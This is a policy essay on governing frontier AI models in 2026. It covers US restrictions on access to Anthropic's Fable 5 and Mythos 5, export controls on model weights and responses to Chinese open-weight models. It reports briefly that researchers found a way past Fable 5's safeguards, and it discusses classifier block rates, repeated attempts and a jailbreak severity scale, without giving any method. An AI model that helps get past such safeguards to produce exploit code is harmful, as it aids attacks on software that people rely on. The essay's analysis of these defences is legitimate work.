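Release documents could make these claims easier to check. Casper and colleagues found that many model cards lack basic details about filtering, such as how much data the developer removed. A required document could state what kinds of material the developer filtered out, how it measured the result, which attacks it tried and what those attacks recovered. Developers would have to leave out details that help attackers. O'Brien's team published its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out.

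Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether a model uses extended internal reasoning and whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer. Users would then know which risks remained, though they could still switch the monitoring off on their own machines.

After release, researchers can sometimes trace an altered model to its original by comparing the weights. Developers can also build an identifying signal into the weights, which differs from watermarking the model's text or images. A hosting site could use either method to find models related to one with its safeguards removed, and to check whether the original licence still applied. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified versions.

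Tracing a model's origin works best when nobody tries to hide it. Merging several models or distilling one into another can obscure the origin of the result, and mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. False matches could also lead a site to remove a harmless model. For now, tracing is most useful for investigating models that someone has already reported.

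## Government control over who may use hosted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected partner organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use the model for defence.

Providers of hosted models can control who uses them. They can check a customer's identity, for instance from payment details or an official document. In a vetted-user scheme, they approve particular people or organisations for a model that others cannot use. With staged access, they start with a small group and let in more people as they learn how the model is used and where the safeguards fail. Companies can do all of this on their own, but in the summer of 2026 the US government began asking to see models before their release and deciding who could use some of them.

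These measures have gaps. An identity check does not reveal what a customer intends, a criminal can steal an approved account, and nobody can vet hundreds of millions of users individually. Anthropic responded on 9 June by launching Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners, with fewer safeguards. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so the arrangement depends on Fable 5's safeguards.

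### The voluntary review

A week before that launch, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary government review of covered frontier models. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, and may work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive it first. The order aims to give defenders early access, and lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might need such models. The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the partners receive it, so the public may have to wait longer.

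The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that dangerous models could escape this voluntary review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It added that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

The criteria are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, as the law firm Ropes & Gray observed. Trusted partners would also get the best models before their competitors did. Companies had some reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, thought companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts.

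### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

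Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

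Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

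OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on the day of the second letter. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials also had to approve the users one by one. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

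| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners | Not yet launched |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet launched |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Small group known to officials |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding more | Small group known to officials |
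| 8 July | General public | Vetted partners | Cleared for a broad launch |

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials discussed the framework privately with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

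The framework covers only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release.

In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. A start-up with a capable closed model would therefore have had to plan for a review under rules that only its larger competitors had read. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading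 developers' models before release.

The administration has since sought broader promises. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) gives the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 31 January 2027 for minimum oversight standards. The accord is not legally binding, and those deadlines cover how companies oversee their models rather than who may use them.

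### Is using a model an export?

Export law normally covers sending goods, software or technology abroad. It also covers giving technology to a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Someone who uses a hosted model gets only its answers, not the weights or the source code.

The Commerce Department had long treated this kind of use as outside its powers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in late June 2026. In its letter to Anthropic, the department took the opposite view. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as stretching laws about transfers of technology to cover mere use.

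The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence service. They can impose the requirement privately through an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China.

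The regulation applies to specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter to Anthropic covered nationals of every foreign country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement.

The department could argue that a model's answer is sometimes itself controlled technology, for example when the model writes a working attack for a foreign user. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading, in which the letter targeted dangerous outputs and not AI models in general. But the licence requirement applied regardless of what the user asked for, including help with a legal document.

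Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the department does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

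S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which other departments must review. This does not fully answer the representatives' question, which was about the separate procedure for emerging technologies.

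Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). They would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep the models running for Americans. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the directive exceeded the 2018 act.

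Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which could leave the court with nothing to decide, but he did not give up the department's claim to this power. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access to it for almost three weeks. Most could fall back on an older model, which limited the damage. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but it was asking for urgent relief, which gave it a reason to put its case strongly. Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost.

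Some of those who lost access were defenders. The Glasswing partners were without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, which interrupted work that would have helped to measure the risk the order was meant to reduce.

The shutdown may also have made foreign customers less willing to depend on American models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". These examples show that competitors used the shutdown in their marketing. They do not show that many customers switched, or that the shutdown caused Z.ai's release, since Z.ai cannot have built the model in a day.

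Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. A ban on foreign nationals would affect a smaller share, since some have become US citizens, but it could still keep many engineers from working on their own company's best model.

### A new classifier

The main technical result was a new safety classifier, an AI filter that screens Fable 5's requests and answers. If it detects a request that looks dangerous, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them is still far from anything dangerous. It considers the Amazon technique this kind of minor bypass.

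The new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

A rate of 99% protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The real danger is probably smaller, because Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which helps it detect and stop repeated attempts.

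There is little evidence that the episode reduced the overall risk of cyberattacks. When Anthropic gave weaker models the tasks in the Amazon report, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack. Someone whom Fable 5 turned away could therefore have used another model.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. If that is right, Fable 5 was already well protected on 12 June, though officials may not have known it then.

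Closer cooperation may prove more useful than the classifier. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began to draft a common scale for the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Severity would depend on how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it.

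According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique was simple to use, but it worked only for a narrow task and added almost nothing to what existing tools could do. An agreed scale would have let officials compare it with other known bypasses before deciding whether it justified a shutdown.

### The security case

In his letter, Lutnick gave a wider reason than the one in the Amazon report. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

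Anthropic's own statements support part of this case. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards keep users of the public version from those abilities, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Officials who learned of a bypass within days of the launch could not be sure how much it unlocked. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that if the safeguards failed, this could help a hostile actor attack fragile financial systems and infrastructure.

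A shutdown is also reversible, which is a good argument for a short pause while officials investigate.

The argument is weaker for a rule based on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 and a British safety tester would have lost it. A foreign intelligence service could probably have opened an account in an American's name. The order also cut off the Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had already selected for defensive work, although the government let some of them regain access first.

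### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics call the result a secret licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it, although Congress never explicitly gave it that authority. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that companies have no room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk.

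What Lutnick wrote after lifting the controls supports the charge. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it decided two weeks after a competitor had lost two models in one evening.

The letter to Anthropic did not formally break the executive order. The order states only that its section on frontier models authorises no licensing requirement, and the Commerce Department relied on export law. But a review is hardly voluntary if the government can use another law against companies that decline it.

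Without published rules on who may use a model, outsiders could not easily detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that grants one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other.

Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In August a California judge found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling establishes why the Commerce Department acted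 in June. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest officials were worried about more than one company, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

Most of these critics do not object to the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Some bills before Congress would create such a process.

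China already requires every AI service for the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch. More than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A country can therefore require approval and still have a busy AI industry, but the number of registrations doesn't measure whether the Chinese assessments catch dangerous hacking abilities.

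### The exemption for open models

The August framework's request for early access applies only to capable models whose developers do not publish the weights. The risk alone would suggest the opposite, since only the provider of a hosted model can respond to a problem after release. This exemption also gives a company that dislikes the review a reason to publish the weights.

The exemption for open-weight models is probably too weak an incentive to change the plans of a company that depends on subscriptions. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day delay takes up about a sixth of that time, whereas publishing the weights lets other companies sell the same model. The exemption could matter more to a developer such as Meta, which has released both closed and open models.

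Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. The framework relies on companies wanting to cooperate with the US government, and Chinese developers have little reason to. This explains why it leaves out foreign models, but not why it leaves out American ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies, which is probably not what the administration wants.

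Open models also limit how long any control on users can work. After Moonshot published the similarly capable Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Anthropic could still decide who used Mythos 5, but an attacker with enough hardware could get similar help without its permission. The vetting had given defenders a few months to find and repair flaws. To give them more time, governments would also have to slow the spread of weights through export controls or limits on publication.

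## Whether published weights can still be restricted

The United States already has an export control on model weights but has never enforced it. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips. The control did not cover models whose weights anyone could download. Eighteen months later, after a Chinese company released an open-weight model close to the American frontier, US policymakers were debating whether to restrict open-weight models too.

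### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting them required a licence, which BIS would normally grant for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and normally refuse for everywhere else. Companies based in those countries or in the United States did not need a licence if they kept the weights in a secure facility. The facility could be in a third country, but not in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

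The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A developer in Brazil could therefore have needed American permission to send its own model to a customer in India.

BIS was mainly worried about theft. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could have permanent access to everything the model could do, and after one leak it would be hard to stop further copying. The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or API, because that doesn't transfer the weights. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead restricted use.

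Published weights were exempt partly because export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, as the National Law Review explains. BIS also gave policy reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", citing safety research and translation apps that small companies had built on open models.

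BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since people would have little reason to steal a model if they could download a better one. Advances in open models, including those from Chinese developers, would therefore have exempted more closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on hacking tests in November 2026. If it had also matched it on the general benchmarks that the rule relied on, closed American models below that level would have become exempt.

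The exemption also created an incentive to publish weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that a country outside the favoured group could free a model trained on controlled chips from American export rules by publishing its weights. Gomes argues that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls. This is a good objection if the controls were meant to keep capable AI away from rivals, but if they were meant to prevent theft of the best closed models, the exemption did little harm as long as those models stayed ahead of open ones.

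### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

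Formal repeal has taken much longer. BIS sent a rule to the White House budget office for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress.

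The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case, so it could in theory later penalise a company that ignores the rule now. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that BIS planned to formally repeal the rule by the end of September.

### Options after Kimi K3

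The Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system yet built. Independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026).

The case for restricting Chinese models goes beyond their possible use by hackers. In August the think tank CNAS (2026) complained that the models' safeguards were weak and that their answers followed the views of the Chinese Communist Party. It added that China's military was adopting them, and that their spread among American firms was displacing American open-source developers. The full article, in Just Security, concedes that when a company runs the weights entirely on American hardware, no data goes to China and nobody in Beijing can interfere with the service, but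 it considers this insufficient protection because the models are so complex.

Officials, legislators and commentators have considered several measures:

| Option | Whom it binds | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone who exports American technology to the developer | Sales of chips and software to the developer | Downloads of its models |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their contractors | Use in government work | Other private use |
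| Security advisory | Nobody | Adoption by cautious companies | Use by people who ignore it |
| Liability for hosts | Cloud companies and model repositories | Easy access through American services | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Sanctions | Americans, and foreign banks that want American business | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | Private use of copies people already have |
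| Action against distillation | Developers that copy American models, and people who sell them access | Some future copying | Use of models already published |
| General ban | Everyone in the United States | Open use by companies | Secret use, and use abroad |

An Entity List designation restricts what a company can buy but does not bar it from publishing its models. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. The listing may have slowed the company, but it has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended the change until 10 November 2026. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS added no entities to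 the list in the first half of 2026.

Procurement bans can affect more than government offices. A large contractor may drop a model everywhere rather than keep separate systems for its government work. But contractors do not always know which models they are using, because many products are built on fine-tuned Chinese models and model cards often leave out important details.

The main advisories come from CAISI, which has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. According to CNAS, a DeepSeek model that CAISI tested never refused to help with hacking or online scams, while similar American models almost always refused. This finding is useful to a company choosing a model for customer service, but it also shows scammers which model to use.

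In September, Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, discussed liability for companies that host models. Few customers run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, so a rule on hosts would affect most commercial users. A host liable for its customers' crimes would have to monitor those customers closely or drop the model, and many would probably drop it. Customers could then move to a host abroad.

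Lawfare also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Full sanctions would stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its hosted service or investing in the company, which could leave it with less money for its next model. Their effect on free weights is less clear. Someone who downloads the weights from an American website pays Moonshot nothing, and the main US sanctions law has an exemption for "informational materials" that may or may not cover weights.

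The broadest proposal predates Kimi K3. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI models, including open ones, from China or exporting them there, as Just Security described at the time.

The measures in force are much narrower. CAISI publishes its evaluations. Texas, New York and other states have banned DeepSeek from government devices, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove it from its systems. Since May 2025, BIS has warned companies about the possible consequences of letting others use American chips to train or run Chinese models. Host liability and sanctions were still proposals in September, and a general ban was still hypothetical in November.

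### Distillation as a reason to restrict a model

A government could also act against a model because of how its developer made it, regardless of what the model can do. CNAS accuses Chinese developers of relying on smuggled chips, overseas data centres and the distillation of American models. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter rejected the charge that Kimi was based on stolen material, according to CEPA, a think tank. They distinguished distillation, which every major laboratory uses, from unlawful misappropriation.

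That distinction makes sense but is hard to apply. A developer that opens thousands of accounts under false names to collect a rival's answers breaks the rival's terms of service and possibly the law. Another developer might train on AI-written text it found on public websites without contacting the rival. Officials may not be able to tell from the finished weights which of these happened. They would need the rival's account records or the developer's training data, and the rival has a commercial interest in the result.

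Action against distillation is more promising for future models than for published ones. Closed-model companies can close suspicious accounts and warn each other about them, and a law could punish people who resell access. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, these measures would slow them down. But banning a published model because it was distilled would mainly hurt companies that had built products on it in good faith. A ban on all models trained on another model's outputs would also apply to many American models.

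### Who would obey a ban

A common objection to all these measures is that nobody can enforce a rule against a file that people have already copied. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints".

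A ban on published weights could have a large effect even though no government could find every private copy. Hugging Face and GitHub are American companies and would take down files if the law required it. Downloads would continue from Chinese sites and file-sharing networks, but many businesses would avoid those. A bank or hospital is unlikely to run a prohibited model in secret, because its auditors or employees could report it. A ban would probably end most open commercial use in the United States within months.

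For the largest models, the hardware is another point of control. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is compressed to half a byte, the weights take up:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the model. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. But renting 18 chips, at an assumed $2 an hour each, costs only $36 an hour, which most criminals can afford. They would have to rent from a company, though, and the law can require that company to check its customers.

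The Diffusion Rule contained an early version of such a check. Cloud companies were to be suspicious if a customer whose parent company was outside the favoured countries wanted to train a model above the threshold. They were to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Checking who is running a model would be harder. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but an attacker might need 18 chips for an afternoon. Cloud companies do not normally inspect what customers do on rented machines, and an attacker could also use a foreign cloud company or a stolen account.

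Hardware will also become a weaker point of control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that better algorithms and model designs make AI cheaper and let it run on more kinds of devices. A capability that needs 18 chips today may run on a desktop computer in a few years. Most downloads are already of models small enough to run on ordinary machines, where a cloud check would have no effect.

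Whether a ban can be enforced well enough therefore depends on its purpose. If the government wants to stop American businesses from depending on Chinese models, only businesses need to obey, and most would. A ban meant to stop hackers would depend on the people least likely to obey it, although checks by cloud companies would hinder some of them, mainly those without the skill or money to get hardware elsewhere.

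Copies made before a ban would gradually fall behind newer models. This would matter to a company that competes on quality, but an attacker can still use an old model against a hospital that has not updated its software.

### What one country's restriction can buy

Even a perfectly enforced restriction leaves people able to use the best model it does not cover. When the US government shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the models still available included foreign open-weight models, which were months behind in hacking ability but were improving. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal less than three weeks later as evidence that a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remain available elsewhere. Anthropic's new safeguards also contributed to the reversal, so it cannot be attributed to the availability of other models alone.

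The same limit applies to a ban on Chinese open models. In December, Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability, and that Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. If Ergo were the best open model left after a ban, users who obeyed would lose about:

177 − 93 = 84 days of progress

This figure is rough because it treats the two models as if they were released at the same time, and the gap could be larger for a particular skill such as hacking. It is also an upper limit on how far the ban would set attackers back, since those who kept a private copy of Kimi would lose nothing. Twelve weeks could be valuable if defenders used them to fix software. But the gain would shrink as soon as any other developer, American, European or otherwise, published a better model, and in the meantime businesses would pay more or accept a weaker one.

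Unilateral limits still have some value. In August, Just Security published an argument that controls can gain time but cannot determine which country leads once models spread openly. To gain more time, a government would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar limits. China's cooperation would matter most because China can stop Moonshot from publishing a model.

### China's two aims

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi next spoke about risk awareness, security and control. He also traces the phrase about open source to a 2017 government plan that predates modern language models. He thinks Beijing wants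 both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

China has good reasons to keep publishing model weights. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies Chinese policy, explains that China cannot build up computing hardware as fast as the United States, so its companies release models and let developers around the world improve them. Open releases also attract investors and staff to start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says that cheap open models help factories, logistics networks and robots use AI, which produces data for improving the models. American chip controls do little to prevent this because they are aimed mainly at training.

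Beijing could start restricting open releases once models are good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese computer systems. Webster finds this more plausible than restrictions driven by fear of dissidents using open models. He doubts that officials are very afraid of such dissidents, because people in China must identify themselves to use the main online platforms, which the state watches closely. Officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 dangerous enough to restrict.

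Chinese officials were already discussing limits before Xi spoke. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release. By August the Jamestown Foundation saw signs of a tiered system, in which basic models would stay open, officials would review frontier models, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

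On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

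Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft does not restrict hosted access, but it seems to give less protection to future open releases. The American rule exempted weights as soon as a developer published them, whereas the Chinese draft exempts what is already public. Its provision for simplified licensing suggests that a developer might need permission to publish a new model on the list. If so, China could have a form of release licence before the United States does. The effect will depend largely on the final list and on how often officials refuse permission.

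The draft also weakens the popular argument, criticized in a July Lawfare piece, that the United States should not regulate AI because China will not. China already regulates public AI services, and it is now considering controls on the models themselves.

### If China stops publishing

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open weights and considers what this would mean for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to control the AI it depends on. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) had already described how widely other countries had adopted Chinese open models and how this could make them reliant on Chinese developers.

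A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers could keep using and fine-tuning it, but could not download new versions. If Chinese companies offered their newest models only as hosted services, which the October draft would allow, the ministry would have to send its data to the provider to use them and could lose access at any time.

Lawfare compares the situation to China's expansion in telecommunications, when subsidised equipment made some countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its own network, and it needed a rival supplier, also Chinese, to do so. Open weights create a weaker dependence, but a country that runs them still needs chips, cloud services and technical staff. According to Lawfare, China also wants to supply much of the technology around the models.

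If Chinese companies published less, the loss to these countries would depend on who else publishes. By Raschka's figures, switching from Kimi to Ergo would put them about three months behind in general ability, and they would also have to move their products to a different model. The loss would grow if American companies also published less once they no longer had to compete with free Chinese models. Countries with enough money could train their own models, as Switzerland did with Apertus.

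A retreat would also slow the spread of hacking abilities to people who cannot get them from a hosted service. American restrictions on Chinese weights would slow it less, because they would apply only after publication and mainly to people who obey American law.

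## Free-speech limits on rules for weights and synthetic media

American restrictions on published weights would also have to survive court challenges. The First Amendment forbids federal and state governments to abridge freedom of speech, which rules on weights and synthetic media can both do. A licensing requirement may stop a developer from publishing a weight file, and a synthetic media law may punish people for their posts, require the posts to be removed or force authors to label them.

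Judges first decide whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the law may still stand, but the test depends on what the law targets. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a law aimed at particular topics or views must pass strict scrutiny, so it must serve a compelling government interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit.

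EU law lacks the strong American presumption against licences and content-based rules. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression but allows limits that are necessary and proportionate. The AI Act has a lighter labelling duty for deepfakes in obviously satirical or artistic works, so that the label does not spoil them. China's constitution mentions freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating it.

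### The encryption cases

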